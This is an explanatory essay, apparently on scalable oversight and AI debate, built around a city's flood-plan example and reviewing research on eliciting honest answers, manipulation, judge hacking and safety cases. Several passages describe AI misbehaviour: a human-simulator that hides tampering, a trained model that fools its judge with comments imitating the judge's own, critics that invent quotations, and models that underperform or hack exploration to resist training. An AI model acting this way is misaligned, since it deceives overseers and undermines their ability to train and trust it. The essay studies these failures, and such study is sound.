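Outsiders may also disagree with the residents even when nobody has been manipulated. If a community has happily moved uphill and let the river flood its lowest streets, people who still live on those streets might give it a low score. Christiano and colleagues see such differences as a serious complication, though they think the basic idea can probably work.

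The more unfamiliar a future's technology and customs are, the harder it is for a judge to tell whether people there are happy because life is good or because something has altered what they want. A judge who can't tell will be tempted to rely on what the residents say about their own lives, but then the AI could again improve its score by influencing them.

### Advertisements that the marketer never considered

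An AI can easily compare futures that differ only in its own actions, because planning already involves predicting the results of many possible actions. Comparing futures that differ in someone else's actions is much harder. To protect a viewer from a marketer, for example, the AI has to work out what the viewer would have concluded if the marketer had shown a different advertisement.

It isn't obvious which alternatives should count. A marketer who cares only about paperclips might never have considered the other 999 advertisements. If the AI includes only advertisements this marketer might really have shown, most of the pool could be paperclip propaganda, but if it includes others, someone has to decide which ones. A similar problem arises when the AI reasons about future copies of itself that will make their own choices. Christiano and colleagues think this could easily remain unsolved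 even if researchers build an AI that answers plain questions honestly.

The AI also has to predict as well as the attacker does. A marketer who can plan five years ahead must be able to predict where many different advertisements would lead. An equally capable AI can hopefully make the same predictions and notice that most of the advertisements don't lead to paperclips. The AI can't help if it doesn't know the marketer exists.

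Christiano and colleagues expect the most likely case to be an intermediate one, in which the AI knows that a marketer is trying to influence the viewer and roughly what the marketer wants, but can't work out which particular advertisements the marketer considered. The AI might predict that the viewer will end up loving paperclips, just as a chess player can predict losing to a grandmaster without knowing the moves. They hope the same rough reasoning can also predict what the viewer would have thought without the marketer, which they call plausible but far from certain.

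### When most possible futures go wrong

Averaging assumes that most of the possible people are thinking well. Christiano and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which they aren't. People stay sane only in a certain kind of atmosphere, and small changes to it do no obvious harm at first but drive people crazy so slowly that an outsider can't see when the decline starts.

Suppose the AI considers 1,000 gas mixtures, and 900 of them eventually derange the people who breathe them, again by making them love paperclips. With the earlier scores, the paperclip future now averages 91 points and the ordinary future 7. The AI would conclude that people who breathe ordinary air hold an odd minority opinion.

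The AI can't distinguish this case from the advertisement using the scores alone. In both, a special situation leads to an unusual conclusion. The advertisement is special because somebody chose it for its effect, and the air is special because people need it to think. The damage is worst when most people go wrong in the same direction, as they do here. If the 900 each developed a different obsession, their scores might largely cancel out.

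Christiano and colleagues would let the AI depart from the average across situations when there is a good argument for doing so. For example, if the situations differ in which gas people breathe, the AI could give more weight to the one most like the conditions humans are adapted to, without having to understand what the other gases do to the brain. They reject the simpler rule of trusting whatever would have happened by default, because that may include manipulation by a marketer.

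This works well for air, since everyone knows what people normally breathe. Normal conditions are much less clear for someone who deliberates for a thousand years or takes advice from a very capable AI. A family, a job and eight hours of sleep might be a sensible start, but the city would have to decide which features of ordinary life matter. Christiano and colleagues suggest changing conditions slowly, shielding people from some changes, and perhaps making agreements with other AIs to limit the pace. They see this as a challenge any fast-changing society would face, and think it is easier than stopping a manipulator because there is no opponent trying to outwit people.

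### What the AI would have to answer honestly

These defences need an AI that honestly predicts what people in each future would conclude, and whether those people are healthy humans or actors hired to look happy. Developers can't check these predictions directly, so they can only reward correct answers to easier questions and hope the AI stays honest on harder ones.

Christiano and colleagues explain why that may fail. Training could produce an AI that reports what it believes, or it could produce what they call a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after seeing the same evidence. The two give the same answers wherever people are right.

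Suppose engineers grade 10,000 answers about the city's pumps and river gauges without making a mistake, and both AIs get a perfect score. Then someone tampers with a gauge so skilfully that no engineer would notice. When the city asks whether the gauge is reliable, the honest AI says no and the human simulator says yes.

Now suppose the engineers mark 50 of the 10,000 answers wrongly, because they always overlook one kind of corrosion. The simulator learns to overlook it too and still scores 10,000. The honest AI scores 9,950, so the training favours the simulator.

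Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove versions of both results. They count an answer as honest if it gives whatever the AI considers most likely to be true, so an honest AI can be mistaken. Their theorems concern AIs that earn the highest reward available in every situation they are trained for:

- If the people marking the answers make mistakes that an AI can learn to predict, every AI of this kind will simulate the markers instead of being honest.
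- If the markers make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce a simulator.

The second theorem shows that if a training method doesn't favour one AI over another when both do equally well in training, we can't be certain it will produce an honest AI, even when all the feedback is correct. The theorem doesn't show that honest AI is impossible, or that such a method will probably produce a dishonest one. It also doesn't cover methods that favour the honest AI in some other way, such as through feedback based on what is happening inside the network. The word "impossibility" in the title therefore overstates what the theorem proves.

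The theorem about predictable mistakes looks more worrying for the city, because its engineers will certainly make some. But random mistakes needn't have the same effect, since an AI can't learn to copy them. The proof also assumes that an answer affects only the AI's reward, while the city would act on the answers. Both theorems assume that the AI and the engineers divide the world into the same set of facts. An AI with very different concepts might not have a clear honest answer to give.

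Christiano and colleagues, who did not claim to have a solution, said that if they had to cope with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many different answerers and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. An answerer that goes wrong will most likely repeat what a human would say, so a warning that no human would have given deserves attention even if only a few answerers give it. The idea fails if training rewards any of the answerers for being alarming. The researchers also expected that these methods would almost certainly break down for large enough models that had learned to carry out optimization of their own.

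### Advice that a human might have given

Another way to limit manipulation is to restrict what the AI may say. In a proposal called learning by teaching, an AI gives a person advice and watches what they do. It treats a permanent change in the person's behaviour as a sign that the advice was useful. The paperclip advertisement would pass that test, so the proposal also limits the AI to advice that a human might have given.

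This should rule out anything that overwhelms the engineer in a way no human speaker could, but it still allows lobbying. People often give every argument for a position and none against it, so an AI could do the same for levees without saying anything a human wouldn't.

The proposed repair uses debate only in the AI's assumptions about people. In the original version, the AI assumes that people make nearly the best decisions after receiving the best advice. In the revised version, it assumes they do so after hearing a debate in which at least one side gives the best advice. This doesn't require a second AI, because a single AI that starts with this belief can work out that presenting both sides would lead to a good decision. It should do something else only if it expects an even better result.

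This removes the AI's reason to think one-sided advice is enough, but it depends on the assumption being true. If the engineer would still choose wrongly after hearing a good argument on each side, the AI will trust a decision it shouldn't. The assumption also doesn't cover debates in which both sides mislead.

The limit is hard to enforce because developers need a model of what a human might say. A common safeguard in training language models has a similar weakness. Developers reward the model for good answers but penalize it for moving too far from an earlier model that imitates human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this penalty may do little to restrain a capable AI in a new situation.

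Suppose an imitator has learned from thousands of conversations with engineers, and the river then rises above five metres for the first time. The imitator has no examples of engineers in this situation, so it can't rule out many responses. It might assign a 1-in-1,000 chance to engineers answering every question from then on with "build levees". An AI rewarded for promoting levees can do this, even though real engineers never would.

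The penalty measures how surprising the AI's behaviour is to the imitator. A pattern with a chance of 1 in 1,000 costs at most

log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits

The AI uses the same number of bits in total whether it repeats the advice ten times or a million times, because the imitator learns to predict the advice after the first few repetitions. If the developers allow the AI 20 bits over its lifetime, it can advocate levees forever and use only half of them.

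Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this for an ideal imitator. Once something simple and unprecedented has happened, an AI can earn close to the highest possible reward at a small penalty, however careful the humans were. More examples make simple new events harder to find, but so slowly that the developers can hardly relax the limit. Cohen and colleagues think current systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way. But when they trained a language model under such a penalty, it exploited its imitator's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour, with results they describe as bad but not catastrophic.

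Their alternative is an imitator that asks a human for help when it is unsure. In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version would take too much computation to run, and they had no way to test a practical one. In the city's case, the AI would also stop to ask questions when the river passes five metres, when the engineer has the least time to answer.

### Searching less hard

The city could also limit how hard the AI searches for persuasive statements. Suppose one in a million of the things a human-like speaker might say would overwhelm the engineer's judgement. An AI that looks for the most convincing statement might find one of these. If the AI instead picks at random from the most convincing 1%, it can make a dangerous statement at most 100 times more likely, or one in 10,000. Researchers call this method quantilization.

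Nobody has to say which statements are dangerous for the calculation to work, but those statements must be rare in human speech, and someone has to choose the percentage. If it is too high, the AI's advice will be little better than a typical person's, and if it is too low, the danger returns. One suggestion is to start with a very cautious setting, hold a debate about whether to loosen it slightly, and repeat this until the answer is no. That seems reasonable as long as the early debates are sound, but a debate that had already become slightly manipulative might approve the next step.

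*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* tests the method on a much simpler problem. A weak AI judge sees only 4 of a picture's 36 squares and has to say what the picture shows. A consultant that sees all of it proposes an answer and picks the squares most likely to convince the judge. When the judge couldn't adapt, searching harder made the consultant's answers less accurate on all six sets of pictures, by 3.1% to 22.8%. When an opponent picked some of the squares, accuracy stayed roughly level.

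Debate's best accuracy was never more than 2.9% above that of a consultant that didn't search at all, so searching less protected the judge almost as well as adding an opponent. When the judge could learn from the squares that the AIs chose, debate and consultancy were about equally accurate. However, random squares from these pictures were already quite informative, while 4 random pages of the flood plan might contain nothing useful to the engineer.

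### What else the judge takes away

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* finds that a correct verdict does not limit what else the debaters convey to the judge. For example, if the winning debater keeps choosing true stories about failed buyouts, the engineer might rule correctly that the generators are too low but also become convinced that buyouts never work. The city could look for this by asking the engineer about buyouts before and after the debate, and asking the same questions of a colleague who hadn't read it.

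## Experiments with debates and with human and AI judges

The simplest way to test a debate is to hold it on a question whose answer the experimenters already know, but the question about the flood plan has no known answer. Krueger had the same worry about stand-ins in general, since developers can check a stand-in only on questions that the reference process settles quickly, but want to use it on questions that would take that process far longer.

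Suppose a debate matches the engineer's considered verdict on all 1,000 test questions, each of which takes the engineer an hour. By a standard rule of thumb, the developers can be about 95% confident that the debate goes wrong on fewer than 3 in 1,000 questions of this sort. They can't say the same about questions that take a year. If they treat the engineer's thinking as a black box, they can't rule out a whole class of questions on which the debate fails, because a perfect score only shows that the test contained none of them. To draw conclusions about the year-long questions, they need a theory of how the slow thinking works, for example that a year of it consists of the same kinds of steps as an hour.

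Even a single disagreement is hard to interpret, as with Krueger's two copies of one person, one with AI helpers and one without. An experimenter could learn more by giving the unaided copy extra time. Suppose the two copies are engineers, and the one with helpers approves the flood plan while the unaided one rejects it. If the unaided engineer approves it after another month alone, the helpers probably just saved the other engineer a month.

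Nearly all the experiments so far use questions with known answers and measure how often the judge gets them right. Some recent ones also measure judge hacking by checking whether an AI learns to fool the judge during training. A stand-in could do well on both measures and still fail to predict what humans would conclude after thinking for longer.

### Hidden passages

In the early experiments, debaters usually argued about a text that the judge couldn't read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used this setup and found that debate beat consultancy when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters, especially after optimizing them for persuasiveness. A 2024 study led by Kenton let the judge see everything the debaters saw. According to Carro and colleagues, in this setting debate no longer consistently beat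 asking the judge directly, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

So part of the early success came from debaters delivering evidence. That helps an engineer who has a week to read 900 pages, because she is in roughly the same position as someone who can't see the document. But we learn less from it about whether debate can make up for the hydrology she never studied.

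### Checking an answer and believing it more

The engineer will also have read the AI's plan before any debate begins, and may already have made up their mind from reading it. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers in Britain 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants made a guess, read GPT-4's answer, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. Half of them also received research suggestions from the same AI, meant to help them check its answer.

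The suggestions didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who didn't. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so both groups could have done about as well by accepting every answer without the roughly 16 hours of research each person did. When the AI was wrong, reading its answer made people more confident in that answer, and doing the research made them more confident still. Several had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of the suggestions would have led a non-expert towards the right answer.

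This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. It is a problem for both the reference process and the stand-in. Here, another 20 minutes of thought took people further from the truth whenever the AI had misled them first. A long deliberation that starts with the AI's plan might do the same.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people chatting with an AI outperformed both the AI and people working alone. On factual questions, people who never chatted with the AI did best, and longer conversations were associated with more wrong answers. Hard questions take longer to discuss, so the conversations may have done no harm. But the pattern also fits people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise trusting the AI.

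Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses at the rest, with an even chance of being right each time. Alone, this person gets 70 right. An AI gets 75 right, spread evenly over the questions. If the person uses the AI's answers for the 60 questions they don't know, together they get 40 + 0.75 × 60 = 85. This looks like successful supervision, although the person caught none of the AI's errors on those 60 questions.

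The same issue affects the usual comparison with consultancy. A judge who always trusts a consultant with assigned answers scores about 50%, so debate doesn't need to be very good to beat that. A tougher comparison, called open consultancy, lets the AI argue for the answer it prefers. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any such protocol had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant.

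### Debates for people who start out wrong

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported the most encouraging recent result with human judges, though they too assigned the consultant its answer. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write debates about ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Each debater got three turns of at most 100 words. The 507 participants lacked expertise, and about half began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Someone who believes this is also likely to get more specific questions wrong, such as what American policy on supersonic aviation was in the 1970s.

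Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 of 92 people) among those who read a debate and judged it alone. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who questioned a consultant.

The debate group happened to start with lower accuracy, so the comparison favors debate. Guessing at random after the debate would also have raised their accuracy, from 41.3% to 50%, and 92 people guessing at random would get 53 or more right about 9% of the time. But a larger pool of judges, including people who read a debate before joining a group discussion, were right 61.3% of the time after reading, which random guessing is unlikely to explain. Debate probably did help these people, though they were still wrong on nearly four questions in ten.

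The judges' confidence helped predict whether they were right. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only about 28% of judges. The city could act on confident verdicts and send the rest to a slower procedure.

The experimenters also combined individual verdicts into group votes. The best method weighted each vote by confidence and was right 65.3% of the time after the debates. Discussion didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% when groups of two to four people discussed a debate for three to ten minutes. These discussions were very short, so longer ones might still help.

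A different test measured whether people who read a debate on one question had learned something that helped them answer another question about the same subject. They were right on the second question 58.4% of the time, close to the score on the original question, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance.

### AI judges, alone and in panels

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is almost certainly not due to chance. Many of these models already knew the answers, so they had less to gain from the debates than the people did.

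To imitate a judge who starts out wrong, the experimenters instructed the models to hold a false belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because a model that sticks to an assigned belief may simply be following its instructions, unlike a person who is actually mistaken.

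Using several unreliable AI judges instead of one can improve accuracy if they don't all make the same mistakes. If seven judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 71% of the time. If all seven make the same mistakes, the majority will be right 60% of the time, no better than a single judge.

The panels in the study behaved more like copies. Going from three AI judges to seven produced no significant gain. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion mostly made the minority give in, whether or not it was right. In three-judge panels of copies, a lone judge who started with the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge who started with a wrong answer adopted the right one 17.7% of the time.

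Mixed panels did better. With seven judges drawn from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority gave in more often when they were wrong than when they were right. The experimenters had also given these judges different personas, so they can't tell which kind of variety helped. Still, a developer who wants a jury of AIs has reason to use more than one model.

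### When a critic has something to add

A developer who uses debate to assign rewards needs a judge that can tell good work from bad. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests this with programming problems and visual puzzles. A stronger AI, the proposer, solves a problem, a copy of it decides whether to agree with the solution, and a weaker AI judges whether the solution is right. The judge sees the whole problem, so its only disadvantage is that it is less capable. The paper compares debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer.

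The study scores judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises incorrect ones. If 65% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 65% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only about 39%.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
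| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection as if it were testimony. An engineer also gains nothing from a debate by writing "the opponent disputes the height of the generators" without opening page 412 to check. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a debate, a developer could test whether the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and whether the judge checks the critic's claims.

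Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. Their false approval rate fell by 7 to 10 points, which matters for training because each false approval rewards a mistake. The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the improvement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. This is in slight tension with the theorems on debate, which depend on long exchanges for much of their power, though a single programming problem may not need a long exchange.

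Even if debate works when the critic knows more than the judge, a bigger gap may not be better, because the judge also has to follow the argument. Engels and colleagues (2025) studied oversight using Elo ratings, which chess uses to predict who will win. According to the summary in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Carro and colleagues suspect that debate works best at intermediate gaps. However, the people in their experiment benefited more than most of the AI judges, even though they were presumably the furthest behind the debaters. Nobody has varied the gap for human judges in a controlled way, and the city's gap will grow every time it buys a better AI.

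### Judge hacking during training

Debates may stop informing judges once training rewards the debaters for winning. Kenton and colleagues tested this by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition maths, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. They had an answer key but used it only for measurement. In the comparison condition, the model wrote solutions and the judge scored them, with no critic.

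Without a critic, the model soon learned to hack the judge. Its rewards kept rising, but its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. It began adding comments to its solutions that were written to look like the judge's own. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

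With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there, and the judge remained about as reliable as before. Rewarding the model directly from the answer key gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra points. A method whose accuracy peaks and then collapses is dangerous even if the peak is high, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall.

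The result depended on restricting the critic. Kenton and colleagues limited its objections to 150 words because critics without a limit had overwhelmed the judge with sheer length. They think that players in debate training will probably learn to hack the judge by default unless developers restrict them. The word limit has a drawback, since some errors in a river model would take more than 150 words to explain.

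They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and wrote in capital letters, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply, even though the solver used its reply partly to shout back.

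Another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, used a similar set-up and found that the solver became more accurate while the critic got better at fooling the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to easier problems, which the model could mostly solve before training. The two studies suggest that debate can improve the AI that does the work without making the debates honest.

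Both studies used maths, where every answer is right or wrong. In the flood plan, it would be harder to tell persuasive judgements about what the city should value from sound ones, and the city would have no accuracy curve to check.

### Letting the AIs agree

Some researchers think debate's problems come from making the AIs compete. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares debate with collaboration on 620 difficult questions where two strong AIs disagreed and one of them was right. In the debates, each AI had to defend its original answer. In the collaborative version, the AIs looked for the particular premise or step they disagreed on, and could change their minds. A much weaker AI then gave the final answer.

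| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Both AIs argue separately | 57.0% |
| Collaboration | 62.1% |
| The better of the two AIs, without a judge | 64.6% |

One of the two AIs was always right, so a judge who chose between them at random would have scored 50%. Judging from the debates was therefore no more accurate than guessing, and less accurate than judging from the two AIs' separate arguments.

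Collaboration did better, but the judge contributed almost nothing to it. The AIs agreed at least 96% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted their joint answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the AIs persuaded each other of the right answer. Sometimes they agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, and the judge accepted that too. The city would have got a slightly better result by finding out which AI was usually right and using only its answers.

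Jiang and colleagues assume that both AIs are trying to give correct answers, and say that both debate and collaboration are vulnerable if they aren't. This assumption removes most of the reason for having a judge. Their results are more useful as a warning about debate with weak judges. When they varied the judge for one pair of AIs, collaboration led by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, while debate led by about 3 points with stronger ones. A judge apparently needs a certain level of ability before hearing both sides helps.

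### Judging research proposals

Unlike maths problems and multiple-choice exams, judgements about whether a piece of safety research is worth doing have no answer key. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test from the opinions of experienced AI safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and four researchers independently scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores.

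At first, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. The final test keeps 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, on which estimated human agreement is 77%.

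The best AI model in August, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs. Most models scored near chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a model's score can be off by about 10 points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. But skill at other tasks doesn't seem to guarantee good judgement about research.

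*SoundnessBench* (2026) compares AI verdicts on machine-learning proposals with those of experts, and shows how much the AI verdicts depend on the prompt. With a standard prompt, the older model Llama 3.3 70B recognised every sound proposal but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the unsound proposals, but its rate for sound ones fell to 74.4%. If such a model judged debates, the wording of its prompt could similarly affect whether it accepted more unsound arguments or rejected more sound ones.

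TASTE measures whether a model shares the preferences of researchers who have talked the matter over. Those researchers may share a mistake, and TASTE has no ground truth about which research would succeed to check them against. A commenter on *TASTE* also doubted that there were "enough resources for either to give a considered opinion". Even so, TASTE comes closer than the other experiments to measuring agreement with longer human thought, because part of its scoring standard comes from people who had the chance to reconsider.

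### Comparing a debate with longer thought

None of these experiments checked whether a debate predicts what people would conclude if they thought for much longer. TASTE holds no debates, and Baig and colleagues wanted reliable labels rather than a measure of how opinions change with time. The experiment would be expensive but not impossible. It might run as follows:

1. Collect 100 yes-or-no questions about real plans, none with a known answer.
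2. For each question, have one engineer decide alone in an hour, and another decide after an hour of AI debate. Seal both verdicts.
3. Give the question to two separate groups of three engineers, with no AI, for a week. Record each group's verdict every evening.
4. Compare the sealed verdicts with the groups' verdicts.

Step 3 takes 600 working weeks, or about 13 years of one person's work.

The second group shows how well the slow process agrees with itself. Suppose the two groups agree on 80 questions out of 100. If each group reaches the usual verdict with probability p, then

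p² + (1 − p)² = 0.8

which gives p ≈ 0.89. Even a stand-in that always predicted the usual verdict would match a given group only 89% of the time, so nobody should demand 99% from a debate.

The experimenters should then look at the 80 questions on which the groups agreed, especially those where a week of thought overturned the quick verdict. Suppose there are 20 of these. A debate that only reproduced the engineer's first impression would still match the groups on the other 60, or 75% of the total, but on none of the questions where the week of thought changed the answer. If the debate also matched them on 15 of the 20, it would have produced in an hour some of the results that took the groups a week.

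The evening verdicts could help answer Krueger's question about slower problems. If the debate matched 85% of the verdicts from the first evening, 78% from the third and 70% from the last, the developers should expect it to match even fewer of the verdicts reached after a month of thought. A steady 85% would be much better evidence that debate can stand in for longer deliberation, although the second week might not resemble the first.

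The experiment could also measure unwanted influence without defining manipulation. In some extra debates, the experimenters would secretly instruct both AIs to steer the judge towards approval in a randomly chosen half and towards rejection in the other half. If judges approved 70% of plans when the AIs were steering them towards approval and 50% when the AIs were steering them towards rejection, the secret instructions would account for the 20-point difference, whatever methods the AIs had used.

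Krueger's two copies could also take part. A further group would have AI helpers for the week. Whenever this group's verdict differed from an unaided group's, the experimenters would give the unaided group the documents the helpers had cited, but not the helpers' comments on them. If the unaided engineers then changed their minds, the documents had probably persuaded the aided group. If they read the same pages and still disagreed, someone should look closely at what the helpers said.

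## The contents of a complete specification

Before comparing debates with longer thought, the city would have to write down exactly what kind of debate it was testing and what the debate had to achieve. The fullest published attempt at such a document is the 2025 safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues. The sketch concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company, so the city couldn't simply copy it, but it shows how much someone would have to establish before trusting a debate.

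### What a safety case is

A safety case is an argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted it (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

The argument starts with one claim and splits it into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. For example, the claim that a pumping station will keep running in a flood might split into three: the generator is above the water, it has fuel for three days, and the staff can start it. The evidence would be a survey, a delivery record and a drill. The argument also includes "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence. One defeater here would be that the staff had practised only in daylight.

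A sketch has the same structure, but much of its evidence doesn't exist yet. Researchers write one to find out what is missing.

### The setting and the four claims

Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI that is only somewhat better than people at AI research. It might sabotage the research, for example by inventing results. The company therefore uses two copies of it. One advises developers but can't run code. The other works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the datacentre. They don't ask it questions that involve value judgements.

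These limits are supposed to make the setting low-stakes, meaning that a few mistakes can't do much damage. But a single mistake about the generators could flood the city, and approving the flood plan requires value judgements. So the city can use the structure of the argument but not its conclusion.

The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has taught the AIs to play the debate game well.
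2. AIs that play the game well give mostly correct answers.
3. The error rate stays low while the company is using the AI.
4. At that error rate, the AI can't cause unacceptable harm.

### Whether training worked

Playing well means that neither debater could score much higher by changing its approach. The evidence for this would include a proof that such debaters can exist with realistic computing power, and a finding that scores have stopped rising during training.

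But scores also stop rising if an AI avoids trying certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Suppose a debater knows a good argument against levees but never uses it, to keep people from learning it. The debater is then never rewarded for the argument, so training never makes it more likely to use it.

Buhl and colleagues therefore want "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the AIs aren't passing up much reward. One idea is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's score hardly falls, it probably wasn't holding much back, although this assumes the opponent isn't holding back either. Buhl and colleagues say nobody knows how to get robust guarantees, and call this a major gap.

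More recent evidence suggests that the gap matters. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained language models to underperform on selected tasks. The models then resisted further training meant to bring out their abilities in biosecurity and AI research, while still doing well on related tasks. Leading models that hadn't been trained to underperform sometimes reasoned explicitly about limiting their exploration when given enough information about their training. The experiments show that exploration hacking is possible, but not that ordinary training produces AIs that do it successfully.

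UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also posted the sketch online, where one commenter argued that a universal guarantee would be almost as hard to obtain as alignment. Such a guarantee would have to make the AI reveal anything it knew that people could verify, even a password nobody could guess. This objection is strong against a guarantee for every possible AI but weaker against one for a particular system. The commenter thought some cases of exploration hacking were manageable, but also expected debaters to keep improving a little with more training, so developers wouldn't know when they had done enough.

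### Whether good debaters give correct answers

Nobody can check the AI's hardest answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare the debate with a reference process. In that process, a simulated human judge assesses every possible argument and counterargument, through to the end. Nobody could run this process in practice. The developer has to show that a debate gives nearly the same answers as the process would, and that those answers are mostly true.

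The theorems on debate help with the first part if the arguments are stable. The second part is harder. Some truths may rest on experience that nobody can lay out in steps, so the full set of arguments would miss them. Ambiguous words such as "station" may also let some false conclusions survive, because the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which has no cross-examination.

The October 2026 protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* improves this part of the case, and its inventors expect its stronger guarantee of honesty to make training much more stable. But the protocol also requires stable arguments, and it doesn't handle truths that people can't argue for step by step.

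### Good human input

The sketch also assumes "good human input", so the developer has to show that people don't share too many mistakes and that the simulated judge answers as they would. Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates on questions with known answers, such as maths problems, though good results there might not carry over to other subjects. They expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

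An experiment by Liu and colleagues illustrates the difficulty. They had AIs debate which suspect was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. In most debates, one side used a style designed to exploit a bias, such as jargon, fallacies or extra length. This side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Each of 369 people judged one debate, and on average the style moved their verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a margin of error of nearly six points.

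The experimenters kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical debate might show a smaller effect. They also tested only debates in which one side used these styles, and the effects might partly cancel out if both debaters learned them. Still, a debater in training would search for whatever sways judges, with far more attempts than the experimenters had.

To tolerate some shared mistakes, Irving proposes letting the opponent overrule the human answer on a small fraction of questions, ε. A claim then wins only if its support would survive that many errors. The difficulty is deciding which questions to count. Suppose ε is 1%, and questions about this flood plan make up less than 1% of everything engineers normally get asked. The opponent could then overrule every answer about the plan, and the city could never approve anything. If the city instead counts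 only the questions asked in debates, it has to trust engineers to answer 99% of them correctly, including any strange ones the AIs steer them towards.

Irving suggested choosing ε by raising it until the debates stopped producing useful answers, then lowering it slightly. This gives the city about as much protection as it can have while still getting useful answers, which may be less than it needs. Irving also suggested estimating how often people are wrong by using larger teams with more time, though this works only where more time makes people more accurate.

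### Whether the remaining errors are harmless

An AI may behave differently after its training ends. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose to keep training it while the company uses it, with debates about every answer and action. This makes sense when the company can tolerate the mistakes the AI makes before each correction, but retraining can't reverse a mistake such as a city demolishing a street.

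To show that the remaining errors are harmless, Buhl and colleagues assume that each one does as much damage as it could, then ask how many the AI would need to succeed at sabotage. Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions in a session, 1% of its actions are bad on average, and sabotage requires 25 bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of 25 or more in one session is about 1 in 24,000.

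But errors needn't be independent if the AI is choosing when to make them. An AI that behaves perfectly in 99 sessions and badly throughout the hundredth also has a 1% error rate. Resetting the datacentre prevents copies from passing messages between sessions, but they might all respond to the same rare cue anyway.

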